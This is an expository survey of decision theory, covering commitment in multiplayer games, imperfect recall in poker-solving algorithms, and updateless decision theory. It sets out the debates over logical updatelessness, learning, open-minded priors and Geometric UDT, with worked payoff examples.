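With three or more players, a player can gain by committing to a strategy even in a zero-sum game. In Conitzer's table, player 1 gets 1 at equilibrium and nearly 2.5 if she can commit. Adding a third player who makes no moves, and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two's, makes the game zero-sum without changing what player 1 gains by committing. So a program that plays an equilibrium in a game like this might do much worse than if it committed to its best plan.

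The guarantees behind the two-player programs also fail when there are more than two players. Pluribus, which plays six-player poker at a superhuman level, refines its blueprint during play without any proof that this is safe. *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives an example with three players. One player changes her strategy so that she wins 1 from one opponent and loses 1 to the other. Her total is unchanged, but the opponent who now loses 1 has a reason to change his strategy too. With only two players, anything the opponent gains must come from the player who made the change, so a program can detect the harm by checking its own losses.

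Li and Huang tested resolving without a safety check on two toy forms of poker, Kuhn and Leduc. With three players, 80% of updates on Kuhn and 12% on Leduc noticeably increased the most that any one player could gain by deviating. They prove an upper bound on this increase, which a program can calculate after each update by finding each opponent's best reply within the subgame. If the bound is too high, the program keeps its blueprint. In their experiments this check accepted no harmful updates, and it accepted 86% of the standard method's updates on Leduc. The check only ensures that a refinement does little harm, and doesn't tell the program which of several equilibria to aim for.

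### Programs that forget

CFR keeps a running total for every action at every information set, so large games need a lot of memory. A program can use less memory by discarding information, such as which cards it held in an earlier round. It then has imperfect recall, and small regrets at each information set no longer guarantee a small regret overall.

Suppose a program first bets or checks, forgets which it did, and then has to call or fold. Its payoffs are:

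| First move | Then calls | Then folds |
|---|---|---|
| Bets | 3 | 0 |
| Checks | −10 | 1 |

CFR leaves out the program's own probability of having bet or checked, so at the second decision it gives both pasts equal weight. Calling scores 3 − 10 = −7 and folding scores 0 + 1 = 1, so the program learns to fold. Since it will fold, checking is better than betting, and it ends up with 1. It has no regrets at either decision, although betting and then calling would bring 3. *Computing Maxmin Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games with Imperfect Recall* (2016) gives a two-player example in which a strategy without such regrets can be worse, by any amount, than what the player could have guaranteed herself.

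The loss is sometimes small. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) proves a limit on CFR's regret for one class of games in which players forget. In three small games, including a dice version of poker, forgetting saved a good deal of memory and increased regret only slightly.

A program that forgets is in the same position as the absent-minded driver, and can do better by choosing a whole strategy than by choosing acts one at a time. But unlike Nesov's player, it hasn't learned anything that makes the best plan look like a mistake.

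## Whether to be updateless about logic and mathematics

Nesov's player learns by observation how a coin landed. An agent can also learn by reasoning alone, for example by calculating a digit of pi or the output of a predictor's program, and the result can make its best plan look like a mistake. People who agree that an agent should be updateless about coins disagree about whether it should also be updateless about the results of calculations.

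### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi instead of a coin. Odd counts as heads, when Omega may pay you, and even counts as tails, when it asks for the $100. Omega tells you that the digit is even, and you have a computer that can check. Before you check, paying looks worth $4,950, just as it did with the coin. After you check, you know that the digit is even and could not have been odd. Someone who pays when a coin lands tails can say that she does it for the sake of a world that might have been, but you can't say that here.

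A commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether you would still pay if Omega used the 10,000th positive integer instead of the digit, or the smallest non-negative integer, or just 0. All of these are even, and you would have to go back to a very ignorant state of mind to think 0 as likely to be odd as even. Anyone who would pay for the digit but not for 0 needs to say where she would stop paying, and why.

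The best reason to pay Omega when the digit is even comes from delegation. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* contrasts a "smart" agent with a "stupid" one that can't calculate the digit and should agree to pay. Suppose the stupid agent has to write a program that will meet Omega on its behalf and will be able to calculate the digit. Deciding whether the program should pay when asked is the same as deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The stupid agent accepts, so it writes a program that pays despite knowing that the digit is even. If the smart agent refuses to pay, it isn't the agent that its earlier, more ignorant self would have chosen to become.

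However, the right answer depends on exactly what Omega predicts. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega finds out what you would have done by running a copy of you and telling it that the digit is even. If the copy checks, it finds that the digit is odd, concludes that it is a simulation, and can pay without costing you anything. If the digit is even, you confirm this by checking and refuse to pay. You therefore get $10,000 if the digit is odd and nothing if it is even, an average of $5,000, which is more than you would average by paying whenever Omega asks.

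Omega can rule out this trick by predicting what you would do if you had checked the digit and found it to be even. But a commenter under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* objects that this question has no answer when the digit is odd, because a correct check would have shown it was odd. You could suppose that the check malfunctioned, but then you have to doubt your own reasoning.

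### Agent Simulates Predictor

Calculating too much can also hurt an agent in Newcomb's problem. In the version called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can run the predictor's program and work out whether the opaque box holds the $1,000,000. The predictor can't run the agent's program, but it accepts stronger mathematical axioms than the agent does and can use them to prove what the agent will do.

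An agent that updates on its calculations finds out what is in the opaque box, treats it as settled and takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor can prove that the agent will do this, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't run the predictor's program might have taken only the opaque box, as in the ordinary problem, and got $1,000,000. The faster agent's calculation has the same effect as making the boxes transparent.

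An agent that is updateless about calculations can also run the predictor's program. It takes one box whatever the result, and the predictor can prove that it will.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

To be updateless about calculations, an agent needs probabilities for mathematical statements that it hasn't settled. A logical inductor provides them by working like a betting market. Each day it sets a price between $0 and $1 for each of a growing list of statements, and simple programs trade at those prices. The inductor chooses prices that prevent any of these programs from making unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The price of a statement serves as its probability. For example, if late digits of pi are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to a particular one being 7.

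*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes two obstacles to building a decision theory on such an inductor. The first is that the agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take. Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and a trader with most of the market's money bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes the market and takes the $5. Because the bet applied only if the agent took the $10, the trader gets its money back and can make the same bet the next day.

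The agent can escape by exploring, occasionally choosing an action at random. But if someone is predicting the agent, it can learn the worse action from exploring. Suppose it keeps the bill it takes and also gets $100 times the probability that a predictor gave to its taking the $5. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't tell when the agent is about to explore. When the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, and the $10 bill brings $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and gets about $10 a day, although it could get about $105 by reliably taking the $5.

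The second obstacle, which Garrabrant calls "no updatelessness for computations", remains even if the predictor can foresee when the agent will explore. Suppose the agent computes a bit that the predictor doesn't know and thinks is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The predictor does know what the agent would do if fed a false value for the bit, which avoids the objection about malfunctioning checks. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0.

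| Policy | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Always take the $5 | $5 | $105 | $55 |
| Take the $5 on 0 and the $10 on 1 | $5 | $110 | $57.50 |

If the agent finds that the bit is 0, there is no reward to win, so it takes the $10. If the bit is 1, nothing it does now can change what it would have done on a 0, so it takes the $10 again. This is the worst policy in the table. An agent that foresees this before it finishes the calculation would want to commit to taking the $5 whatever the bit turns out to be, because that raises its average payoff from $10 to $55.

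A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by going back to its prior. Its present beliefs are its prior conditional on what it has learned, so it can leave the bit out and choose a policy for both of the bit's possible values. A logical inductor has no such prior to recover, because its prices on the hundredth day aren't the first day's prices conditional on some fact. Garrabrant mentions an earlier attempt to supply one, called universal inductors, and says that it doesn't work for this purpose.

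Solving logical counterfactuals wouldn't remove this obstacle. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, a post by Demski from the same year, supposes that a correct account of them exists. An agent that knows the digit of pi is even can then ask what would follow if it paid Omega. The correct answer is surely that it would be $100 poorer, not that the digit would have been odd.

Demski's first substitute for a prior was a sequence of similar problems, such as muggings that use consecutive digits of pi. The agent follows whichever strategy would have done best on average so far. About half the digits are odd, so the agent pays. But if the sequence contains only the even digits, paying never brings a reward, so the agent refuses. The advice therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of sequence, much as UDT's advice depends on its prior. The method can also go wrong if an early decision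 has permanent effects.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski's next proposal, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), finds something like a prior inside the inductor itself. If the agent has to act at stage n, it first stops at a much earlier stage, f(n), and does the following:

1. At stage f(n), it estimates the expected utility of each policy on a list. A policy here is a program that takes the inductor's later prices as input and returns an act.
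2. It picks the policy with the highest estimate, apart from occasional exploration.
3. It runs the inductor on to stage n, gives the chosen policy the new prices, and does whatever the policy returns.

In the mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays as long as the digit is too hard to calculate by stage f(n), because at that stage it gives odd and even the same probability. In Garrabrant's example, an agent deciding at an early stage, when it doesn't know the bit, should similarly choose to take the $5 on a 0.

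The method solves Agent Simulates Predictor if the predictor has enough time to work out which policy the agent will choose, and the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction. Taking one box is then the best policy. But if the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% sure that the agent will take one box, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time, averaging about $1,000,050.

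This method doesn't require an account of logical counterfactuals, because the early stage can condition on choosing each policy before it has worked out which one it will choose. Demski argues that there may be no single correct answer to what would happen if the agent acted differently. Instead, each amount of computing power gives a different view of the problem, and none of these views is more correct than the others.

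Someone has to decide how early the policy stage should be. Suppose a creator switches an agent on only if the creator predicts that it will plant flowers. Planting them makes the agent worse off, but still better off than if it had never existed. To choose to plant them, the agent must select its policy before it works out that it exists. If its starting axioms describe the agent itself, or if it begins with sensory data, even the earliest stage may be too late.

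Choosing too early is also dangerous, because the agent's first probabilities are close to arbitrary. Suppose that very early on, it assigns a 1% chance to the existence of a being that will fine it $1,000 unless it ignores everything it calculates later. It expects those calculations to be worth $5. Ignoring them avoids an expected loss of $10, so it adopts a policy of ignoring them. It may later prove that no such being exists, but under the policy it must ignore that proof too.

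Demski sees a real trade-off in how early the agent chooses its policy. Choosing earlier covers more muggings, including those with easier digits, but the agent must take crazier possibilities seriously and wait longer before its policies become reasonable. For example, an agent that pays when Omega uses the number 0 must follow a policy chosen when it still thought 0 might be odd.

Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" that provides no insight, because it works only if someone picks a stage at which the agent already has sensible beliefs but hasn't yet learned the fact it should set aside. The proposal doesn't say how to find this stage. A commenter asked why an even earlier stage shouldn't decide how to use the early one, but then the beliefs at that earlier stage would have to be sensible. Someone else replied that it seemed better in principle to respect people's intuitions about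 which facts to set aside. An AI that sets aside too many could hand control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that sets aside too few could miss chances to cooperate.

The method fails on a form of Troll Bridge in which the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore. Demski sketches a proof, which he hadn't checked in detail, that the agent eventually finds an argument like the one using Löb's theorem and stops crossing, however slowly f(n) grows. He thought the agent would probably keep its chosen policy if it could modify itself, but found this unsatisfying. He wanted an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without regretting its way of choosing.

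### UDT1.01

In *UDT1.01*, a series of LessWrong posts, Diffractor (2024) tried to build such an agent. The series distinguishes plannable observations, for which an agent could have written down a response in advance, from unplanned ones, for which it couldn't or didn't. Conclusions that an agent reaches after thinking for a while are often unplanned. Diffractor admits in the opening post that the attempt "didn't quite succeed", but claims to have got further than earlier ones.

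The opening post calculates how many policies an agent must compare if it plans for every situation. With two possible observations and two possible acts at each of ten steps, the agent can face 1,023 situations, so it has 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. Diffractor adds that early agents also know too little to choose well, and that uncertainty about mathematics makes this far worse.

The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, discusses when an agent should follow its earlier self rather than its present judgement. It sketches a proof that, under certain assumptions, logical inductors come to expect that thinking longer before acting is better. Suppose two acts both look worth $5 now, but an hour's thought will show that one is worth $8 and the other $2. Acting now brings $5 on average, and waiting brings $8. In general, the act that looks best after more thought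 is worth at least as much, on average, as the act that looks best now.

Diffractor says that all the interesting philosophy is in the assumptions. The most doubtful one is that committing to an act now is worth no more than you expect your later self to judge the act to be worth. This fails against an opponent who can see a commitment you make now but can't predict what you would do after a long calculation, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. There, you do better by committing to one box before thinking further.

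The resulting rule tells the agent to use different beliefs for different effects of its act:

- For ordinary effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs.
- For effects on its past, which arise when someone predicted what it would do, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that the prediction affects.
- For effects on branches that didn't happen, it uses the beliefs of its most recent self that didn't yet know which way things would go.

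Another term corrects for mistakes the earlier self expects the later self to make. The agent can also break an implied promise if the stakes turn out to be much higher than its earlier self expected.

The rule for branches that didn't happen would be a better way than Demski's method to decide how early to choose. An agent deciding whether to pay for a digit of pi would go back to its beliefs just before it calculated the digit, when they were as sensible as they could be without that fact. It would refuse to pay if Omega used the number 0 instead, because it never seriously doubted that 0 was even. Diffractor doesn't consult the agent that would have existed if the digit had been odd, since there is no fact about what that agent would have believed.

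Still, the fourth post doesn't prove this extension of the rule to mathematics. The rule needs estimates of how an act affects other branches, and Diffractor hadn't managed to connect UDT1.01 to a logical inductor that could supply them. More recently, Demski has sketched basic results on "tiling" for several versions of UDT in *Understanding Trust*. An agent tiles if its properties persist over time even though it could modify itself. These results are steps towards showing that an updateless agent would keep its rule.

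### Updating on calculations only

A simpler option is to be updateless about observations but update on calculations. The agent still ranks policies by its prior over ways the world might be, but uses everything it has worked out by the time it acts. According to Dai, UDT1.1 isn't updateless about logical facts, so it already behaves like this. It pays when the coin lands tails, but if a digit of pi replaces the coin, it refuses to pay once it has calculated that the digit is even.

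The main argument for this compromise is that it never discourages clear thinking. The agent can always use later calculations to correct a foolish plan it made when it knew almost nothing. The compromise also stops agents from locking in commitments before thinking, which is how commitment races start. And it still handles the predictors an agent is most likely to meet, which respond to what the agent would do after various observations.

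The claim about clear thinking isn't quite true, though, because an agent that updates on calculations can have a reason not to think. In Agent Simulates Predictor, such an agent can foresee that if it runs the predictor's program, it will take both boxes and get $1,000. If it could stop itself from running the program, it might get $1,000,000. An agent that is updateless about calculations has no such reason, because it can calculate as much as it likes without changing which boxes it takes.

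The compromise also loses money in counterfactual muggings that use a digit of pi instead of a coin flip. Its defenders answer that these must be rare, and that an agent that expects one can commit to paying before it calculates the digit, for example by building a simple program that always pays. But the agent would then have to choose its commitment while it still knew little, which is the difficulty the compromise was meant to avoid.

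Similar problems could come up in bargaining. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes parties with different goals who will share an AI. They can fix the weight it gives each goal now, or let the AI calculate the weights later, when it knows more of the relevant mathematics. Weights fixed now will probably look wrong later. But a party that has already worked out that the mathematics favours it has no reason to accept the terms it would have agreed to before, unless it is updateless about what it has calculated.

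Another objection is that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of fact. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we can't cleanly separate statements that are true by logic and meaning from those that are true because of how the world is. The coin in Nesov's story is a good example. It is deterministic, so an agent that knew the laws of physics and the coin's exact position and speed could calculate how it would land, just as it could calculate a digit of pi.

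There are two ways to draw a definite line. One is to count whatever enters through the agent's senses as an observation and whatever it works out internally as a calculation. The other is to ask whether an agent with unlimited computing power would still be uncertain. If you look up the digit of pi in a printed table, you have made an observation by the first test and should pay, but by the second you have learned a mathematical fact and should refuse. The agent's designer can choose either test, but a designer who picks one for convenience can't claim that rationality requires it.

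### Whether the empirical half stands alone

Empirical updatelessness can be defined without logical updatelessness. Given a prior and a model of how others respond, an agent can choose the best policy for the coin case or Alice's card game even if it updates on every calculation it makes.

However, the argument from reflective consistency applies to calculations as well as observations. Before the coin toss, an agent wants to become one that pays, and it wants the same thing before the calculation, for the same reason. Someone who supports updatelessness on these grounds needs another reason to be updateless about the coin but not the calculation. She could say that she cares only about worlds that were possible given everything she can work out, and that a world in which an even digit is odd was never one of them. This position is coherent, but it rests on what she cares about rather than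 on reflective consistency.

There is also a practical problem, because an agent usually does different calculations in different situations. Diffractor points out that if an agent has to learn how its acts affect other branches, its possible selves may disagree about those effects and act at cross-purposes. The two copies who receive the numbers 1 and 2, and win only if one returns A and the other B, succeed because both search the same list of policies in the same order. If one copy thinks for longer and comes to rate the other winning policy slightly higher, both may return A and get nothing. To avoid this, they have to choose their policy using only calculations that both have done. Even an agent that wants to be updateless only about observations may therefore need to ignore some of its own calculations.

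## Whether an updateless agent can learn

In Nesov's problem, the player is assumed to know that Omega is honest and that the coin is fair. A real agent would have to learn such things, and learning usually means updating. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a short entry that Abram Demski last edited in 2026, describes UDT as a theory that works well on well-defined problems but "in some senses, does not learn". Demski gives the full argument in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024).

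### Paying for the same coin every week

Demski begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats every week forever. The coin has landed tails, Omega asks for $100, and you pay. A week later Omega asks again and explains that it is using the same toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what you do after tails and paid you $10,000 for every week in which the simulated you paid the $100.

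Under the prior, each weekly payment is worth $4,950, as in the original problem, so UDT pays every time. Demski assumes that you can afford the payments and that later weeks count for somewhat less, which keeps the totals finite. After a hundred weeks you have lost $10,000, and you have known since the first week that you will never get anything back. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then. He suggests that anyone who doesn't should imagine Omega using a digit of pi instead of a coin.

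Some commenters didn't share this reaction. One saw no difference between the repeated mugging and a single one in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Demski came to think that the example persuades only people who already have the intuition, and that his next example was stronger.

### Lizard World

Suppose your prior gives a 50% chance that you will live on Earth and a 50% chance of Lizard World. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs everywhere, including on Earth. If their reward is worth L dollars, a policy of refusing Omega on Earth scores 0.5 × L and a policy of paying scores 0.5 × $4,950. You should therefore refuse if L is more than $4,950, even if you have lived on Earth for forty years and have never seen one of these lizards.

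Lizard World can have this effect even if the prior gives it only 1%, as long as its reward is more than 0.99 × $4,950 ÷ 0.01 = $490,050. An agent that has to find out what kind of world it lives in needs a prior that gives some weight to a great many possibilities, and some of these are likely to resemble Lizard World.

A commenter objected that agents that update have the same problem. Such an agent might start out fairly confident that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski replied that evidence can lower the probability of that hypothesis, and that people can correct the agent's estimates through feedback. Neither remedy helps a UDT agent, because it keeps using its initial probability for Lizard World.

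Another commenter pointed out that a broad prior would also include worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward, so the effects might cancel. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case, but he doesn't expect everything to cancel. He thinks that unless a broad prior is designed to avoid the problem, other worlds will probably often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does. Nobody has calculated how often this would happen under any particular prior.

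### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two definitions of learning for an updateless agent. P₀ is the prior, and Pₙ gives the probabilities the agent would have if it updated on its first n observations.

- **Learning-UDT:** for every n, there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are ones that UDT would make with Pₙ as its prior.
- **Eventual Learning:** at each time t, the agent makes the decision that UDT would make with P_f(t) as its prior, where f(t) never falls and grows without limit.

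An agent that satisfies Eventual Learning can be updateless about each fact for a while, but it must eventually take it into account. Suppose it always uses the probabilities it would have had ten weeks earlier. If Omega keeps using a single toss, the agent pays for ten weeks, losing $1,000 in total, and then refuses. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its ten-week-old probabilities don't include the latest toss. The agent also stops caring what the lizards would think after ten weeks on Earth.

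Learning-UDT is harder to satisfy because it also applies to P₀. In the mugging that uses a single toss, paying every week is best by P₀ and never paying is best by P₁, so no agent can eventually agree with both. The condition can hold only where the same long-run behavior is best by the prior and by the beliefs of an agent that has learned the facts. Demski asks whether anyone could construct a prior that is broad enough to learn from but contains nothing like Lizard World. With such a prior, UDT would satisfy Learning-UDT unchanged and might still pay when the coins are new. He calls this an open problem, though he thinks Diffractor has made some progress on it.

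Neither condition specifies how quickly the agent must learn. An agent that updates fully at every step satisfies Eventual Learning, with f(t) = t, and it never pays Omega. Demski has slower learning in mind, and he doesn't insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He uses it mainly to point out that when we say UDT solves a problem, we are assuming that the agent has somehow learned which problem it faces.

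### Whether a reason in the prior is a good reason

Demski has an imaginary critic raise the main objection. UDT departs from the act that is best in the agent's actual situation only for a good reason, which is that doing so brings more in some other situation that was possible at the start. An agent that eventually learns ignores such reasons. The critic adds that an agent that updates, even late, would have preferred at the start to be one that doesn't, which is the argument from reflective consistency. We could instead choose a prior with no lasting links between possible worlds, but unless we show that reality has no such links either, we are advising the agent to be deluded.

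Demski concedes that reality might contain something like Lizard World, but he denies that every reason in the prior is a good one. When we set up a decision problem, we stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly, for instance that the coin is fair. We have no such guarantee for a new agent's broad prior. In Lizard World, the agent turns down Omega only because it began with a silly probability.

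The critic answers that an agent has nothing better to trust than its own prior. He cites work by Ben Levinstein to argue that an agent estimating how useful different sets of beliefs would be for its later decisions will rate its own highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think Bob's probabilities are better than hers because he knows more, even if she doesn't know what they are, and she can think the same about her own future probabilities.

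He then supposes that designers want to give an AI the human prior, but can't tell whether it is A or B. Acting on a compromise between the two would be catastrophic according to A. Even the critic agrees that the designers would want the AI to find out which one is right and then use it. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are also still working out which prior they endorse.

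The critic also assumes that UDT would choose to keep its own decision rule if it could switch to another. In 2024 Demski called this a conjecture and knew of no proof. The following year, Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport published some simple results in *Understanding Trust*. UDT1.1 never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, as long as a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting the agent's code, there is an equally valuable one with the same outward behaviour and no rewriting.

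Demski and his co-authors find this unsatisfying, because a UDT1.1 agent fixes all its acts in a single calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. The question is more interesting for UDT1, which chooses one act at a time, but their basic theorem for UDT1 has to assume that the agent faces no coordination problem like the one with the two numbered copies. The theorems also don't remove Demski's worry about priors. They measure policies by the agent's own prior, so they apply just as well to an agent whose prior is half Lizard World, and that agent would see no reason to change.

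A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay argued that an agent using UDT probably wouldn't, in general, choose to keep using it. Suppose a person can either decide today how an AI should act in a thousand years or let the AI decide then. The person's choice is mostly evidence about what other people do, while the AI's choice is mostly evidence about other advanced AIs. The person might therefore not want the AI to act on correlations that the person's choice doesn't share. Demski accepted that a proof that agents would keep using UDT would have to assume that such cases don't arise. He compared this to assuming that nobody rewards agents for how they think, and said it didn't depart much from the spirit of UDT.

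### Revising the prior without updating

Demski was defending a proposal from *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), which starts from the narrower problem that an agent may never have thought of some possibility. Updating can't help, because the agent hasn't given the possibility any probability, not even a low one.

When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with its past actions. It doesn't condition on its other observations. A closed-minded agent keeps to its original plan even when it becomes aware of new possibilities.

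Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken. A predictor chooses whether to dare or swerve, and then Alice chooses. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if both dare. He foresees how she will respond, and he swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does. She therefore plans always to dare, but he dares anyway. It occurs to her only now that he could be a crazy predictor, who dares no matter what.

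Let c be the probability that Alice should have given to crazy predictors. Always daring scores −10c on average, since a normal predictor would have swerved. Swerving if the predictor dares scores −1 against either kind, so Alice should swerve if c is more than 10%. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds equal probability, she compares −5 with −1 and swerves. If c is 5%, she compares −0.5 with −1 and dares, even though she can see that he has already dared. An agent that updated on his move would swerve whatever the value of c, because swerving would then score −1 and daring would score −10.

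A normal predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness. If he knows that c will be more than one tenth, he dares so that she will think of crazy predictors, and she gets −1 where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues define a variant that doesn't revise its plan when doing so would make it exploitable, but they prefer the exploitable version. Swerving is the best plan by the prior that Alice now endorses.

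In the comments on the LessWrong version, *open minded updatelessness*, a critic suggested that Alice could set aside some probability from the start for possibilities she hadn't thought of. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should, but this doesn't tell her what to do once she thinks of a particular possibility. Others worried that rivals would deliberately make each other aware of such possibilities.

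Alice also needs a way to choose c. One suggestion is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of her old hypotheses, but philosophers have objected that a new possibility can change how likely the old ones seem relative to one another. Meacham's ur-priors, the credences an agent ought to have without any evidence, could serve as the starting point if we knew what they were. The proposal takes its name from open-minded Bayesianism, a method for adding hypotheses while learning from data. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the original method loses the usual guarantee of converging on the true hypothesis, and they offer a version that keeps a form of it. So even agents that update can't assume such guarantees hold if they add hypotheses as they go.

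Becoming aware of new possibilities doesn't help in the repeated mugging or in Lizard World, because the agent knew all the possibilities from the start. But one of the proposal's authors commented on Demski's essay that they had also meant to let agents revise their priors by thinking about how priors should be set. An agent might then decide that it should have given Lizard World almost no weight. The proposal leaves open what principle would justify this.

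### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski offered a specific method in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He imagines that designers want a superintelligent AI to be updateless and also to learn what people value. They know that people value either rainbows or puppies and think the two equally likely. The AI can tell which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

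| Policy | Score if only the AI's own world counts | Score if both possible worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column, UDT makes what people value, just as an updating agent would. In the last column, people who value puppies also value puppies in the world where people turned out to value rainbows, and people who value rainbows also value rainbows in the world where people turned out to value puppies. Always making rainbows then scores 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, which beats 95, so a UDT agent makes rainbows even when it can see that people want puppies.

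Values like these may seem odd, because only one of the two worlds exists. Demski points out that something in the actual world can stand in for the other. For example, someone might run a detailed simulation of it, or a person might care about patterns in an abstract mathematical structure that describes it. Diffractor named such hypotheses "nosy neighbors".

Demski's solution is to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation, with the updating policy as the result if they can't agree. For each hypothesis, he works out how much better a policy does than the updating policy if that hypothesis is true. The agent chooses the policy with the highest product of these gains, which is the rule John Nash proposed for bargaining. The rule has to exclude policies that do worse than the updating policy under any hypothesis, since the product of two losses is positive.

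In the last column, there is nothing to negotiate about. Let s be the total share of the two worlds that the AI fills with rainbows, from 0 to 2. The result is worth 100 × s if people value rainbows and 90 × (2 − s) if they value puppies. The updating policy has s = 1, which gives 100 in the first case and 90 in the second. Raising s makes the result worse if people value puppies, and lowering it makes the result worse if they value rainbows. The AI therefore makes what people value. Compared with making only rainbows, this lowers its average from 100 to 95, but the result is worth 90 instead of 0 if people value puppies.

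Other examples do have gains from trade. Suppose rainbow-lovers value filling their own world with rainbows at 50 and filling the puppy-lovers' world with rainbows at 100, while puppy-lovers value puppies at 40 in their own world and 90 in the other. An AI that updates will always give each group what it values, which is worth 50 to the rainbow-lovers or 40 to the puppy-lovers. If the AI instead makes puppies where people value rainbows and rainbows where people value puppies, this is worth 100 to the rainbow-lovers or 90 to the puppy-lovers. Each hypothesis gains 50, and no other policy gives a higher product of gains.

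Demski notes that the chosen policy always maximises expected utility under some prior, but not necessarily the one the designers believe. In the original example, that prior gives rainbows a probability of 9/19 instead of one half, and all the policies in the last column then score the same, about 94.7. He calls this a fair prior, as opposed to an honest one.

A commenter thought the AI should always make rainbows. If people care equally about both worlds whichever hypothesis is true, the AI gains nothing by finding out which world it is in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if the even odds best described what people want. But he meant them to describe uncertainty about people's true values, and he argued that Geometric UDT does better by those values, whatever they are. It does do better than the updating policy, but if people value rainbows, it is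 worth only 100, while always making rainbows is worth 200. Geometric UDT protects people who turn out to value puppies, and someone who accepts the average as the standard can see that protection as a waste.

The method also fails when two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose we add one hypothesis that people want as much noise as possible and another that they want as little as possible. Any change that helps under one does harm under the other, so every acceptable policy leaves both with a gain of zero. Every product is then zero, and the rule no longer ranks the profitable trade above the updating policy. If every hypothesis has its opposite, no policy improves on updating for all of them. Demski expects this to happen often with machine learning, and suggests that a large enough coalition of hypotheses might have to override the rest.

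Whether the method pays Omega depends on how we divide up the prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying loses money under tails, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both results, paying gains $4,950 on average, so the agent pays. In the 2024 essay, Demski had tried treating heads and tails as bargainers who get nothing if they don't agree. You start with $500, and Omega asks up to five times. The product of your final wealth on heads and on tails is 4.2 million if you pay once, 6.15 million if you pay twice and 6.1 million if you pay three times, so you pay twice. This fits the intuition that the first payments in the repeated mugging make more sense than the hundredth, but the result depends on what each side gets if they don't agree.

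### Learning what acts and policies are worth

An agent might not need a prior about predictors if it could learn by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that keep a running estimate of the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. The environment responds to the agent's policy as well as its acts.

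In their form of Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the agent's probability of taking one box. Taking one box brings an average reward of 10 × p, and taking both brings 10 × p + 5. The policy's average reward is therefore 5 + 5 × p, which reaches its maximum of 10 when the agent always takes one box. But whatever p is, the agent finds that taking both boxes brings 5 more. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent keeps exploring and settles on a policy, every act in that policy must be the best one given the policy. Here that means always taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

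Self-driving cars could run into the same difficulty. Suppose a company lets each car choose at random every day between careful and aggressive driving, and finds that careful days go better. Other drivers didn't know which kind of day it was. If the company then makes every car careful and other drivers learn this, they may cut in front of the cars more often, and some of the advantage disappears. Garrabrant's agent went wrong in a similar way when it learned to take the $10 because the predictor couldn't tell when it was exploring.

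These agents do sometimes learn the best policy. In one problem, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will go to and waits there. Avoiding him is worth 10, and meeting him is worth 0 in Damascus and 5 in Aleppo. The best policy is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. Each city is then worth 6.67, so the agent has no reason to move away from that policy. In simulations, agents reached it reliably if they reduced their random exploration slowly enough. In other problems, Bell and colleagues found agents that seemed never to settle on a policy. One such problem was a form of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a loss is ten times as large as a win and the opponent copies the agent's probabilities.

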